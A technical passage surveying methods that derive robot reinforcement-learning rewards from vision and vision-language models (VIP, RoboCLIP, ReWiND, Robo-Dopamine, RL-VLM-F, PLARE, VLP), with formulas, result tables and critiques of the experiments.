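The team tested this on 12 Franka Kitchen tasks, with a goal image for each of three camera positions. A planner tried action sequences in the simulator and chose among them by reward. With VIP, it solved about 30% of the tasks. Success rose to 44% when the planner could consider more sequences, whereas with R3M or ResNet rewards, success often fell. Similarly, the reward in the traffic simulation had failed only once the policy network was large enough. Reinforcement learning had a 40% success rate with VIP and 0% with a reward given only on success.

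For 8 of the 12 tasks, VIP's reward correlated highly with the hand-written reward from at least one camera position. The user therefore still has to find a good camera position, and some tasks may not have one. The goal images also came from the kitchen where the robot was working, so these experiments provide little evidence of how well VIP would work with a photograph that has a stray cup in it.

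LIV, a later model by some of the same researchers, extends this kind of training to text, so the goal can be an image or a caption. It needs videos with descriptions, and evidence suggests it also needs footage of the robot. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave it captions for 17 Meta-World tasks and checked whether its score rose during successful episodes. The correlation between score and time was −0.03 for the original model and 0.55 after training on 100 demonstrations of other tasks in the same simulator.

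### RoboCLIP

A goal image shows only the end of a task. Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCLIP*, compare a whole attempt with a whole demonstration. Their encoder is S3D, a video model trained on HowTo100M, a set of short clips of people performing activities, with descriptions. The procedure has four steps:

1. S3D turns one demonstration video into a vector **z**<sup>d</sup>. The user can supply a caption instead, which goes through S3D's text encoder.
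2. The agent plays an episode of 128 steps. The program saves the camera images, keeps 32 of them, crops them and encodes them together as a second vector, **z**<sup>v</sup>.
3. The agent receives 0 at every step except the last, *T*, where it receives the dot product of the two vectors.
4. A standard learning algorithm, PPO, updates the policy, and the next episode begins.

$$r_0 = r_1 = \dots = r_{T-1} = 0, \qquad r_T = \mathbf{z}^{d}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{v}$$

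RoboCLIP gives a single reward at the end of each episode, but that reward is a graded score, whereas the reward that failed to teach brick stacking was always 0 for a failed stack. A RoboCLIP agent can therefore learn from a failed attempt that is slightly better than earlier ones, though it still has to work out which of its 128 actions raised the score.

With one demonstration video recorded in the same simulated kitchen, agents trained with RoboCLIP learned to move a kettle, slide a cabinet door and open a hinged one. Agents trained with GAIL or AIRL, two methods that learn a reward from demonstrations, generally failed to touch the objects. Those methods received the exact states from one demonstration instead of a video.

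The team also used videos from outside the simulator: animations of a hand pressing a red button and opening a green drawer, and a phone recording of a person opening a fridge. Rewards based on these videos led to two to three times the task performance of GAIL and AIRL on the corresponding Meta-World tasks, before any training on the true reward. In harder tasks, such as pushing a coffee cup or opening a tap, the arm sometimes reached the object but did not finish the task. Fine-tuning on one robot demonstration with recorded actions then improved the reward by about 200%.

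These results depend on training for a fixed number of steps and then using the true task reward to pick the best policy. That selection would be hard to do outside a simulator, because a user who needs RoboCLIP does not have the true reward.

It is unclear how much better a video is than a caption. Captions worked for closing a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button in Meta-World, where S3D matched descriptions to the right scenes. It matched them poorly in the kitchen, so the team used video there. The only direct comparison was an unusual one on the drawer-closing task, in which the team took the vector of a button-pressing video, subtracted the vector for "red button" and added the one for "green drawer". The resulting reward worked better than the reward from the caption alone, which suggests that the video contributed information about the pushing movement that the caption lacked.

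A control experiment is consistent with this. When Sontakke and colleagues used CLIP to compare only the last image of the episode with a caption, the agent learned almost nothing. They attributed this to the missing motion information, though the change of encoder and training data could also have contributed.

The demonstrator's movements can be as unhelpful as the cup. In the sliding door demonstration, the demonstrator swung the arm in a wide arc. The trained agent did the same and missed the handle on its first swing. In the hinged door demonstration, the demonstrator twirled the wrist. The agent copied the twirl, missed the handle and pushed the door open near the hinge. Copying is useful if the user wants the door opened in a certain way, which a score based on a single image can't convey. Otherwise, the agent wastes effort reproducing the demonstrator's habits.

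RoboCLIP did worse with several demonstrations than with one, even though more demonstrations might be expected to help distinguish the task from the demonstrator's habits. It combines the demonstrations' vectors linearly, and its developers suspect that the result may not match the vector of any successful attempt.

### Imitation and inverse reinforcement learning

Sontakke and colleagues call RoboCLIP an imitation learning method, but it uses the demonstration differently from most such methods. In behavioural cloning, the most direct kind of imitation, a network learns which action the demonstrator took in each state. This requires recorded actions, usually many of them, and a demonstrator whose actions the robot can perform. A phone video of a person opening a fridge, for example, contains no motor commands for a robot arm.

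Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that explains a demonstrator's actions. GAIL and AIRL approximate this by training a network to distinguish the demonstrator's states from the agent's and rewarding the agent for states that resemble the demonstrator's. The network learns what to reward only from demonstrations of that task, and one demonstration is not enough.

RoboCLIP and goal-image rewards measure resemblance with an encoder pretrained on other data, so they need only one example. They don't model why the demonstrator did anything, so the wrist twirl counts as much as the opening door.

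Ma and colleagues tested on a real robot how using a reward compares with only copying actions. For each of four tasks, they collected about 20 demonstrations and trained two policies on the same recordings with the same VIP encoder. One policy copied every action equally, while the other gave more weight to actions that reduced the distance to the goal image, as measured by VIP.

| Task | Equal weights | Weights from the VIP reward |
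|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 50% | 100% |
| Push a bottle | 50% | 90% |
| Place a toy melon | 10% | 60% |
| Fold a towel | 20% | 90% |

Each percentage comes from ten trials, so the exact values are uncertain, but the improvement appears in all four tasks. The 20 demonstrations alone were not enough to learn a useful reward, because policies failed every time when the team trained VIP from scratch on only that data.

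### Reward models trained on demonstrations

Work from 2025 and 2026 increasingly uses demonstrations to train a reward model that the user then applies to new tasks. In ReWiND, a network receives the video so far and an instruction, and predicts how much of the task is complete. The label for frame *t* of a demonstration with *T* frames is *t*/*T*. If the video is paired with the wrong instruction, the label is 0 for every frame.

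Demonstrations almost always succeed, so a reward model may never be trained on a failure. Zhang and colleagues create failures by running part of a video backwards. For example, they might cut a ten-frame demonstration of a robot picking up a cup after frame 6, then append frames 5, 4 and 3. The robot now seems to grasp the cup and let go again, so the progress labels rise from 0.1 to 0.6 in steps of 0.1, then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. To prevent the model from predicting progress by counting frames, they give it the position of only the first frame.

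The training data were five demonstrations for each of 20 Meta-World tasks, plus about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot data. The model then had to order failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at new tasks. The rank correlation with the correct order was 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the best alternative, the fine-tuned version of LIV. Without the reversed videos, the correlation fell to 0.56.

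For a new task, the user supplies only a caption. On eight new Meta-World tasks, agents reached a typical success rate of 79% after 100,000 steps, roughly twice that of the best competing reward. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of training raised the average success rate over five tasks from 12% to 68%.

Besides providing the caption, the user watched the robot, reset the scene and signalled each success, for which the agent received a bonus. The team chose the eight simulated tasks partly because the pretrained policy already behaved reasonably on them.

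Labelling progress by elapsed time is also flawed because the label keeps rising even if the demonstrator pauses for two seconds with the drawer half open. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, criticise the rewinding scheme for disregarding what happens in the demonstration. They instead create failures by keeping the video and changing the instruction to a task that the robot did not perform or only nearly performed. They also cut videos off early and label them as partial progress. They generated about 54,000 examples with these two methods and trained two models that score a finished episode against a caption.

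They also tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 real-robot episodes with human-checked labels. No model did well on all tasks. Their own two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, ranked first and fourth, ahead of much larger general-purpose ones. In training on a real robot, rewards from the 8-billion-parameter model led to higher success than those from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but human rewards worked better than either. As of January 2026, general ability with images and text was not enough to evaluate robot video reliably, and training on robot footage helped.

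### Two images judged against a goal image

The goal of an image comparison can be stated in text, as Wang and colleagues do in RL-VLM-F, or shown in a picture. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model that receives a task description, pictures of the start and the goal, and "before" and "after" pictures, each from several cameras. The model predicts how much progress the robot made or lost between the "before" and "after" pictures.

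The prediction is relative to the distance left. Let Φ be progress from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal. For a move from state *p* to state *q*, the model learns to output

$$H(p,q) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\Phi(q)-\Phi(p)}{1-\Phi(p)} & \text{if } q \text{ comes later in the demonstration} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\Phi(q)-\Phi(p)}{\Phi(p)} & \text{if } q \text{ comes earlier} \end{cases}$$

Going from 0.4 to 0.7 covers half of the remaining progress, so H = 0.5. Slipping back from 0.7 to 0.4 loses three sevenths of the progress made, so H ≈ −0.43. This scaling keeps the progress accumulated over a chain of predictions between 0 and 1. Tan's team averages three estimates of Φ: one built up step by step, one from comparing the current state with the start, and one from comparing it with the goal. The last two tend to disagree in unfamiliar scenes, and when they do, an optional check gives the new estimate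 less weight.

The labels for Φ depend on task stages as well as time. People marked the key moments in each demonstration, and every stage between two such moments counts as the same amount of progress, however long it took. This required about 3,400 hours of video and over 100,000 recordings, far more effort than prompting an existing model. For each new task, the team also adapts the model to one human demonstration.

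Tan's model classified the outcome correctly in 92.8% of 180 real attempts at stacking blocks, folding a shirt and clearing a desk. GPT-5 was correct in 83.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 81.1%, and both often classified near misses as successes. With a single camera, Tan's model also scored 83.9%, so its lead over GPT-5 depended on the extra views.

Tan and colleagues also found that the way a program pays out progress matters. The obvious reward is the gain in Φ at each step, the same form that VIP uses. Imagine an arm holding a peg just above its hole, at Φ = 0.9. If it holds still for good, it keeps a total of about 0.9. If it tries to insert the peg, it ends with about 1 on success and about 0 if it loses the peg. With a one-in-five risk of losing it, trying is worth 0.8 on average, so the agent does better to stop. Their reward avoids this:

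$$r = r_{\text{success}} + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a long episode, the two Φ terms add up to a constant that depends only on the starting state. They guide the agent along the way, but holding the peg where Φ is 0.9 earns nothing overall. On three real tasks, success was 85.0% with this reward, 63.2% without the adaptation to a demonstration, and 41.3% without the correction. The guarantee is limited because the program sets *r*<sub>success</sub> to 1 whenever the model's own estimate of Φ reaches 0.95. If the model wrongly scores near misses that high, the agent still learns to produce them.

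Across eight real tasks, agents trained with the progress reward reached 95.2% success after about 150 attempts, compared with 68.0% for agents rewarded only on success. In simulation, the final success rates were almost equal, at 81.0% and 79.9%, but agents trained with the progress reward needed fewer attempts.

When the team changed the background in three of the real tasks, the trained policies succeeded in 51 of 60 trials, down from 58. This tests how well the policies cope with a new background, not how the reward model would behave if the goal picture itself had a different background or a cup in it. Because the model also receives a task description, the words "open the drawer" could in principle lead it to ignore the cup. The team's component tests removed neither the description nor the goal picture, so how much each one influences the model remains unknown.

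## Learning a reward function from comparisons of image pairs

Tan and colleagues trained their comparison model on about 3,400 hours of video. RL-VLM-F, which Wang and colleagues published a year earlier, needs no robot video because an existing generative model picks the better image of each pair. The rest of the procedure closely follows the one Christiano and colleagues used with human judges, except that the comparisons are between single images instead of short clips.

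### The training loop

The program starts with a random policy and a random reward model. It keeps three stores, for camera images, for the agent's experience and for preference labels. On the drawer task, training repeats these steps:

1. The policy moves the arm. The program saves the camera image after each action. It also saves the transition with the reward that the current reward model assigns.
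2. SAC, the learning algorithm from the CLIP humanoid experiments, updates the policy on a random batch of stored transitions.
3. Every 4,000 steps, the program draws 40 random pairs of saved images and sends each pair to the generative model with the goal description.
4. The model first describes and compares the two images. It then answers 0 if the first is better, 1 if the second is better, and −1 if it is unsure or sees no difference. Pairs marked −1 play no part in training the reward model.
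5. The reward model trains on random batches from all the labels collected so far.
6. The program recomputes the reward of every stored transition, and the policy continues training.

The pairs come from the whole image store, so an image from an early failure can be paired with one from a recent success. Training also keeps adding labels for behavior the policy has recently learned, unlike the Pong experiment, which used a frozen reward model.

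The stored rewards have to be recomputed in step 6 because SAC reuses old experience. Suppose an early reward model gave 0.4 to a shut drawer and 0.3 to a half-open one, and later labels reversed the order. Without the update, the policy would train on a mixture of old and new rewards. Wang and colleagues built their program on PEBBLE, a 2021 method for learning from human preferences, and took this step from it.

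In these experiments, the policy receives exact positions from the simulator (39 numbers in the Meta-World tasks), while the reward model receives only images. The results therefore show whether images and a sentence are enough to produce a reward, but not whether a robot could also act from images alone.

### The prompts

The first prompt contains both images and three questions: what the first image shows, what the second shows, and whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal. The second prompt repeats the questions with the model's answers and asks for a single number as the label. Because the second prompt contains no images, a text-only language model could handle this stage, but a mistaken description can't be checked against the picture. Even so, asking for the label directly in one prompt led to lower success on three of the four tasks tested.

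Both prompts are worded the same for every task, and the user fills in only the goal. For the drawer task, Wang and colleagues used "to open the drawer". For Sweep Into, in which the arm has to sweep a green cube into a hole, they wrote "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole", which gives the model a basis for choosing between two failed attempts. The caption they gave CLIP for the same task, "The green cube is in the hole", describes only success. They considered the goal descriptions and the CLIP captions almost identical in meaning, but the difference may have helped RL-VLM-F a little on this task.

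In another task, Pass Water, the agent moves a container of water towards a red circle. The described goal is to get the container as close to the circle as possible without spilling too many droplets. The user doesn't have to specify how to weigh spilled droplets against distance, as they would in a reward formula. The generative model makes that trade-off each time it compares two images, and nothing in the prompt ensures that it does so consistently.

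### The query schedule

| Task | Pairs per session | Steps between sessions | Maximum number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Drawer, Soccer, Sweep Into (Meta-World) | 40 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| CartPole | 50 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Straighten Rope, Pass Water | 100 | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| Fold Cloth | 50 | 1,000 | 500 |

In the Meta-World tasks, this is one pair for every 100 steps. An agent would reach the maximum after 500 sessions, or two million steps. Each pair takes two requests, one per prompt, so the maximum would take 40,000 requests.

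The maximum is far above the 700 human comparisons per robotics task that Christiano and colleagues used, though single frames also require more comparisons than clips. A budget of this size is practical only if the judge is cheap. For Fold Cloth, the team used OpenAI's GPT-4V because Google's Gemini-Pro did poorly on the task, and OpenAI's usage quota led to the limit of 500.

### From labels to rewards

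The reward model is a small image network with four convolutional layers for CartPole and the Meta-World tasks, and a standard 18-layer one for cloth, rope and water. It takes one image and outputs one number. To train it on labels, the program needs to turn two such numbers into a prediction about which image the judge will prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, does this. If *r*₀ and *r*₁ are the rewards of the first and second image, the probability that the judge prefers the second is

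$$P(1 \succ 0) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_0)}}$$

The loss for a pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the image the judge actually chose:

$$\ell = \begin{cases} -\log P(1 \succ 0) & \text{if the label is 1} \\ -\log\bigl(1-P(1 \succ 0)\bigr) & \text{if the label is 0} \end{cases}$$

Training adjusts the network to make the average loss over all labelled pairs small.

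Suppose the first image shows the drawer slightly open and has a reward of 0.2, and the second shows it further open and has a reward of 0.8. The difference is 0.6, so the second image has a 1/(1 + e<sup>−0.6</sup>) = 64.6% chance of being preferred. If the label is 1, the loss is −log 0.646 = 0.437. If the label is 0, the loss is −log 0.354 = 1.037. Other differences give these values:

| Reward difference | Chance that the higher-reward image wins | Loss if the label agrees | Loss if it disagrees |
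|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 64.6% | 0.437 | 1.037 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 | 2.127 |

A label that contradicts the current rewards changes them more than one that confirms them. In the example, the slope of the loss with respect to *r*₁ has magnitude 0.354 if the label agrees with the rewards and 0.646, almost twice as large, if it disagrees.

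The size of a learned difference in reward mostly reflects how consistently the judge chooses. If three out of four labels for a kind of pair favour the wider opening, the average loss is lowest when the formula predicts 75%, which requires a difference of log 3 ≈ 1.10. This holds whether the openings differ by one centimetre or ten. If the labels always agree, a larger difference always lowers the loss, so the difference keeps growing until it reaches the network's limits or training ends.

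The labels also leave the overall level of the rewards open. Adding the same constant *c* to both rewards changes nothing, because it cancels:

$$\frac{e^{r_1+c}}{e^{r_0+c}+e^{r_1+c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{r_1}}{e^{c}\,(e^{r_0}+e^{r_1})} = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}}$$

Rewards of −0.5 and 0.1 thus fit the example labels exactly as well as 0.2 and 0.8. The reward level can still affect behaviour, for instance when an agent can end an episode early.

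RL-VLM-F limits this freedom but does not remove it. Its network ends with a tanh function, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1. Two rewards can differ by at most 2, so the formula cannot assign a preference a probability above 88.1%. Even a correctly ordered pair has a loss of at least 0.127.

This cap becomes tighter as more images fill the same range. If a shut drawer has a reward of −1, a half-open one 0 and a fully open one 1, the predicted preference probability is only 73.1% for each neighbouring pair. With eleven evenly spaced images, neighbours differ by 0.2 and the probability falls to 55.0%. The order can still be completely right, but the network's errors can easily obscure such small differences.

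The cap is low because each item in the comparison is a single image. For a clip, the formula adds the rewards of all its frames, so two-frame clips can differ by up to 4, which allows up to 98.2% confidence. However, bounding the output keeps rewards on a fixed scale for SAC and limits the loss from any one wrong label to 2.127.

### Why train a reward model at all

One reason to train a small network instead of asking the large model about every step is that SAC needs a numerical reward for each transition. An answer of 1 from the large model means only that the second of two images was better. The program could compare every new image with a fixed reference image, but the reward would then take only three values.

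Querying a vision-language model is also slow. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which presents a related method, reports that labeling 10,000 pairs with Gemini took about ten hours, or 3.6 seconds per pair. At that rate, labeling 20,000 pairs takes 20 hours, while making one comparison for each of two million steps would take 2,000 hours, or 83 days. Faster models and parallel requests shorten both times, though quotas and budgets limit how many requests can run in parallel. The small network can score an image without sending a request.

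A trained network also combines evidence from many labels. If the judge mislabels a few pairs of nearly shut drawers at random, correct labels on similar pairs outweigh the errors. This doesn't help with systematic errors, which the network learns as readily as correct labels.

### What the method assumes

Wang and colleagues required a model with broad training and the ability to compare several images, and they judged that Gemini and GPT-4V met both requirements. But Gemini-Pro had trouble with folded cloth, which shows that a model can meet these requirements for one task and not for another.

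The third assumption is that success is visible in the images. To help with this, the team moved the camera in the Meta-World scenes to put the object near the centre of the picture, and made the robot transparent in the simulator. This removes a problem with goal images, where the arm's pose can earn reward without any progress on the task. But in the drawer task, labels can't reward an invisible arm for reaching towards the handle, so the reward changes only once the drawer moves. The team also started the gripper close to the object, so the agent is much more likely to move the drawer by accident and have something to learn from.

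For real robots, one suggestion is to erase the arm from the picture with image-editing software, as in earlier robotics work. None of this takes as long as writing a reward formula for cloth, but a user with a new task has to supply a suitable view as well as a sentence describing the task.

### Learning from a fixed set of recordings

RL-VLM-F has the agent practise for up to millions of steps, starting with random movements, which is slow on a real robot and risky near people. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to existing recordings. The adapted method samples image pairs from the recordings, gets labels with the same two prompts, trains the reward model once and uses it to assign a reward to every recorded step. It then trains a policy without further practice.

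For this last stage they used implicit Q-learning, an algorithm that learns only from actions present in the recordings. It estimates the return *Q* that follows a recorded action and a typical good return *V* for the same state. The policy then copies the recorded actions, each with the weight

$$w = e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$$

With β = 3, an action with a value 0.5 above *V* gets a weight of 4.5, and one with a value 0.5 below gets 0.22. The policy can therefore perform better than the average recording it learned from, much as the VIP reward helped a real robot learn from 20 demonstrations.

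Venkataraman and colleagues tested this in simulation with recordings from random, half-trained and fully trained policies. The random recordings are the most informative test of the reward. With recordings from a fully trained policy, a constant reward for every step already led to 100% success at opening drawers, because copying was enough. These are the results with random recordings, averaged over three seeds:

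| Source of the reward | Open Drawer (success) | Soccer (success) | CartPole (return) | Straighten Rope (return) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth reward | 99% | 30% | −94 | 20.9 |
| Comparisons by Gemini | 91% | 23% | −213 | 16.7 |
| CLIP similarity | 0% | 15% | −2,672 | 13.7 |
| Same reward for every step | 19% | 11% | −2,538 | 8.7 |

The learned reward recovered most of the benefit of the ground-truth reward, though the soccer results vary too much between seeds to support strong conclusions. The simulation is a weaker test of the offline procedure because its preference labels came from the original RL-VLM-F experiments, where the images presumably came from agents training online. The reward model may therefore have learned from a wider range of situations than the random recordings contain.

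In the real-robot experiment, a Sawyer robot arm had to pull one sleeve of a garment up to a person's shoulder. The experiment used recordings of 485 attempts (26,158 steps), including failures, from an earlier study with human participants. GPT-4o labelled 4,000 pairs of ordinary camera images, but the reward model and the policy learned from point clouds, which are sets of 3D points measured by a depth camera. The labels also applied to the point clouds because each image had a point cloud from the same moment.

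The team also changed the program to compare only frames at least a set number of steps apart. Frames from adjacent moments look almost the same, and GPT-4o's labels for them were unreliable.

The tests used a manikin and a second robot arm, a ViperX 300 S, instead of people. Neither appeared in the recordings. The score was the share of the arm that the sleeve covered at the end, over five trials with each of three garments. On the manikin, the new method and DP3, a strong behavioural cloning method, both averaged about 0.9. On the ViperX arm, the new method averaged 0.83 and DP3 averaged 0.32. DP3 kept pushing forward when it should have followed the bent forearm, and the garment got stuck.

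These results show that labels from a vision-language model can help train a useful policy for a real robot from imperfect data. They are weaker evidence about the reward itself, because the two methods also differ in how they learn from the recordings. The team did not run implicit Q-learning on the robot with a different reward, such as a constant one.

### PLARE: a policy without a reward model

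A program that has recordings can also train a policy directly on the labels, without a reward model, as Luu and colleagues do with PLARE. They argue that errors accumulate when a program learns a reward model from labels, estimates returns from that model, and then trains a policy on those estimates.

PLARE also changes the labelling, comparing short clips instead of single images. It shows Gemini the first, middle and last frame of each clip, because one frame was too little to convey what the robot was doing and 30 frames made the requests much slower. The prompts again have two stages, but they ask the model to analyse each moment in the sequence.

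To train the policy, PLARE uses contrastive preference learning, a technique from earlier work with human labels. It keeps the form of the Bradley-Terry model but replaces the rewards. A clip's score is now based on how likely the policy would be to take the actions recorded in it:

$$S(\sigma) = \alpha \sum_{t} \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability (for continuous movements, the probability density) that the policy assigns to action *a* in state *s*, and α sets the scale. If the judge prefers clip σ₁ to clip σ₂, the loss is

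$$\ell = -\log\frac{e^{S(\sigma_1)}}{e^{S(\sigma_1)}+e^{\lambda S(\sigma_2)}}$$

If λ = 1 and the scores are −1.0 for the preferred clip and −1.6 for the other, the difference is 0.6 and the loss is 0.437, as in the earlier example. Training lowers the loss by making the actions in the preferred clip more likely relative to those in the other.

With λ = 1, the loss again leaves a constant undetermined, because the policy could make the actions in both clips less likely by the same factor without changing the loss. The policy might then drift towards actions that appear in neither clip. A value of λ below 1 discourages this. At λ = 0.5, lowering both scores by 1 raises the loss from 0.80 to 1.10, so training favours keeping the preferred actions likely in absolute terms.

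Luu and colleagues tested PLARE on four Meta-World tasks, using 2,500 recorded episodes per task, about half of them successful, and 10,000 labelled pairs. They ran an offline version of RL-VLM-F on the same labels. The figures are success rates over four seeds:

| Training method | Drawer Open | Sweep Into | Plate Slide | Door Open | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying all recorded actions | 61.5% | 49.3% | 39.1% | 57.5% | 51.9% |
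| RL-VLM-F, offline | 67.4% | 65.1% | 49.0% | 65.2% | 61.7% |
| PLARE | 84.9% | 65.5% | 58.7% | 70.9% | 70.0% |
| Contrastive learning with ground-truth labels | 87.0% | 84.0% | 57.0% | 85.0% | 78.3% |

PLARE did clearly better than RL-VLM-F on drawers and plates, and about the same on sweeping. The team tuned one setting for each task, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to make it less sensitive to wrong labels. They suspect RL-VLM-F's reward model would also have needed more tuning in this setting. But tuning doesn't explain the whole gap, because PLARE's average was still higher when every task used the same dropout, ranging from 64.9% to 68.7% across the four values they tried. PLARE also trained faster, taking 0.4 hours for 500,000 steps on the drawer task, compared with 1.3 hours for RL-VLM-F.

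The experiments also support RL-VLM-F's choice to drop pairs without a clear winner. The alternative is to count a tie as half a vote for each image, which pulls the two scores together. The share of pairs that Gemini labeled equal ranged from 3% (Drawer Open) to 36% (Plate Slide). Dropping these pairs raised average success by between 1.4 and 5.2 percentage points. Each gain is small compared with the variation between seeds, but all four tasks improved. A likely reason is that Gemini missed differences between the images in many of these pairs, and treating them as real ties would erase differences that matter.

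On a real Sawyer arm, the team trained policies to open a drawer and pick up a banana from 100 episodes that a person steered by keyboard. With 1,000 labelled pairs and ten trials per method, PLARE had the highest success rates, RL-VLM-F also learned both tasks, and CLIP similarity failed completely.

PLARE is simpler than learning a reward model, but it needs recordings that include the robot's actions. It also learns only from the clips in the labelled pairs, whereas a reward model can score the rest of the recordings or new attempts. And because PLARE has no reward function, a user can inspect only the labels and the policy when the policy goes wrong.

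### VLP: a judge trained for the job

*VLP* (vision-language preference learning, 2025) keeps the comparisons but replaces the general-purpose model that makes them with a specially trained scoring model. This model takes a video and an instruction and outputs a score. For two videos with the same instruction, the Bradley-Terry model turns the two scores into a preference. Because the scoring model scores whole videos, training an agent still requires either fitting a reward model to the preference labels or training the policy on them directly, as described above.

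The training data come from Meta-World and needed no human labels. For each task, the team used a scripted controller to record 32 expert attempts and 32 attempts that stop halfway, such as grasping a drawer handle without pulling it, and added 32 attempts with random movements. The quality of each attempt is therefore known from how the program produced it. GPT-4V wrote varied instructions for every task. From this material, the team built three kinds of training pairs:

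- Two videos of the same task with the right instruction. The better attempt wins.
- Two videos of the same task with an instruction for a different task. They count as equal.
- Two videos of different tasks with an instruction for one of them. The video of the matching task wins, even if it shows random movements and the other shows an expert.

The last kind trains the judge to use the instruction. Without that kind in training, accuracy on such pairs fell from 91.7% to 63.0%. *VLP* reports that training took about six hours on one graphics card because CLIP's encoders stayed fixed and only the layers that combine video and text were trained.

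The team trained the judge on 45 tasks and tested it on five others. Its labels agreed with the ground-truth reward on 97.4% of the test pairs, compared with 57.4% for CLIP similarity. But the test pairs may have been easy. For each task, the program sorted the recordings into two groups of similar attempts, then built each pair from one clip from each group. If the groups roughly separated good attempts from bad ones, the judge rarely had to choose between two similar clips.

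Policies trained with a reward model learned from 100 of these labels per task succeeded 71.0% of the time on average, compared with 62.9% when the labels were computed from the ground-truth reward. The team suggests that Meta-World's own rewards describe some of the tasks imperfectly, which is plausible because those rewards include terms for intermediate steps. But on the button-pressing task, the two sets of labels differed in only 7 of 100 pairs, and success rose from 72.6% to 90.1%. With so few labels, a few pairs can apparently change the result a lot, so the lead over ground-truth labels needs confirmation on larger sets.

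In another test, the instructions named the wrong colour for the object, and accuracy was 97.0%, the same as with the right colour. The team counts this as good generalisation, but it could equally mean that colour words don't affect the judge's answers. That would be harmless with one drawer in view, but not if the user wants the green drawer open and the red one left shut.

VLP requires preparation once per domain instead of once per task. Once the judge exists, a new task needs only an instruction and unlabelled recordings, with no requests to a commercial model. Building the judge required scripted controllers for dozens of related tasks, which Meta-World provides but a household robot would not have. The paper does not include RL-VLM-F among its baselines, so it remains unclear how much this preparation improves results over querying a general-purpose model.

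## Comparisons, scores, ratings and rankings: what to ask the model for

RL-VLM-F asks a generative model which of two images is closer to the goal. The same model could instead give each image a score, sort it into a category such as "bad" or "good", or rank five images at once. The case for comparing two images rests on two premises:

- Models judge relative progress more reliably than absolute progress. A model may not know whether a half-open drawer deserves a score of 0.4 or 0.6, but it can see that the drawer is further open than in another picture.
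- A reward function only has to put states in the right order, so it doesn't matter that a comparison returns no number.

If both premises hold, a program should learn a better reward from comparisons than from the same number of scores. Wang and colleagues state the premise about reliability, calling raw scores noisy and inconsistent. But the works they cite, RoboCLIP and the CLIP study by Rocamonde and colleagues, measured similarity with contrastive models. Wang and colleagues' own experiment is better evidence because it used a generative model.

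### Scores from 0 to 1

The VLM Score baseline in RL-VLM-F prompts the generative model to describe a single image and score it from 0 to 1, where 1 means the goal is achieved. A second prompt extracts the number, or −1 if the answer was uncertain. The baseline uses the same goal descriptions, query schedule and reward network as the main method, but trains the network to reproduce the scores by minimising the squared error.

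RL-VLM-F did better on all seven tasks. To see why, Wang and colleagues plotted both learned rewards against true progress along an expert's episode on each of the three Meta-World tasks. On the drawer task, where true progress is the distance the drawer has moved, the reward learned from scores stayed at zero throughout, so the agent had nothing to learn from. The reward learned from comparisons was noisy, with many small dips as it rose, but it peaked where progress was greatest on the drawer and soccer tasks. It did not peak there on Sweep Into, but it still followed progress better than the reward learned from scores.

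The team attributes the zero to the model's scores during training, most of which were 0, so the network could keep its error low by always predicting 0. Suppose 19 of 20 images score 0 and the other scores 0.4. A network that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of 0.4²/20 = 0.008, and recognising the better image would save only that much. The same 20 images form 190 pairs, 19 of which contain the better image. If the model answers −1 for the other 171, the program drops them. The network that always outputs 0 then has a loss of 0.693 on each remaining pair, because it gives both images the same score.

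The collapse is therefore weaker evidence for the premise about reliability than it looks. Scores that are mostly zeros, with a few correct higher values, still rank the images correctly. The problem may be how the network learned from the scores, and the experiments did not test giving the rare high scores more weight. The comparison method also used two images per query, so it covered twice as many images with the same number of queries.

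### How far the ordering determines the reward

The premise about ordering is false in general. An agent maximises a sum of rewards over time, so the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order. Suppose that pulling a half-open drawer opens it fully seven times out of ten and otherwise jams it shut for good. If a shut drawer earns 0 per step and an open one earns 1, pulling yields an average of 0.7 per step. The agent should therefore pull if a half-open drawer earns 0.5 per step but leave it alone if it earns 0.9, even though both reward functions put the three states in the same order.

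A reward model trained on comparisons produces numbers, but the gaps between them reflect how consistently the judge chooses one image over the other. *RoboReward*, by Lee and colleagues, provides some evidence on how precise the gaps need to be. On three tasks in Robomimic, a simulated robot benchmark, they trained a vision-language model to predict one of three types of reward from a video of a whole episode: success or failure, progress as a continuous number, or progress in five levels. They then used each learned reward to improve a policy that had already learned from demonstrations.

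The five levels worked about as well as the continuous number, so finer distinctions added little. Both came close to the simulator's exact success signal. The learned success-or-failure reward was clearly slower. Since the exact version of that signal worked well, the weakness must come from prediction errors. A likely reason is that a mistake on a five-level scale is often off by only one level, while a mistake on a two-level scale turns a failure into a success. These results support a coarse scale of progress, but they don't show that the order alone is enough, because the five levels still keep the rough distances.

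### Ratings

An existing model can also give ratings on a five-level scale. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) have Gemini rate one attempt at a time with labels such as "very bad", "bad", "ok", "good" and "very good". They argue that a single comparison conveys little information and roughly doubles the input the model has to process, and that the model often reports a difference between two attempts that are about equally good. They also object that RL-VLM-F lets the model answer that it is unsure but then discards the query.

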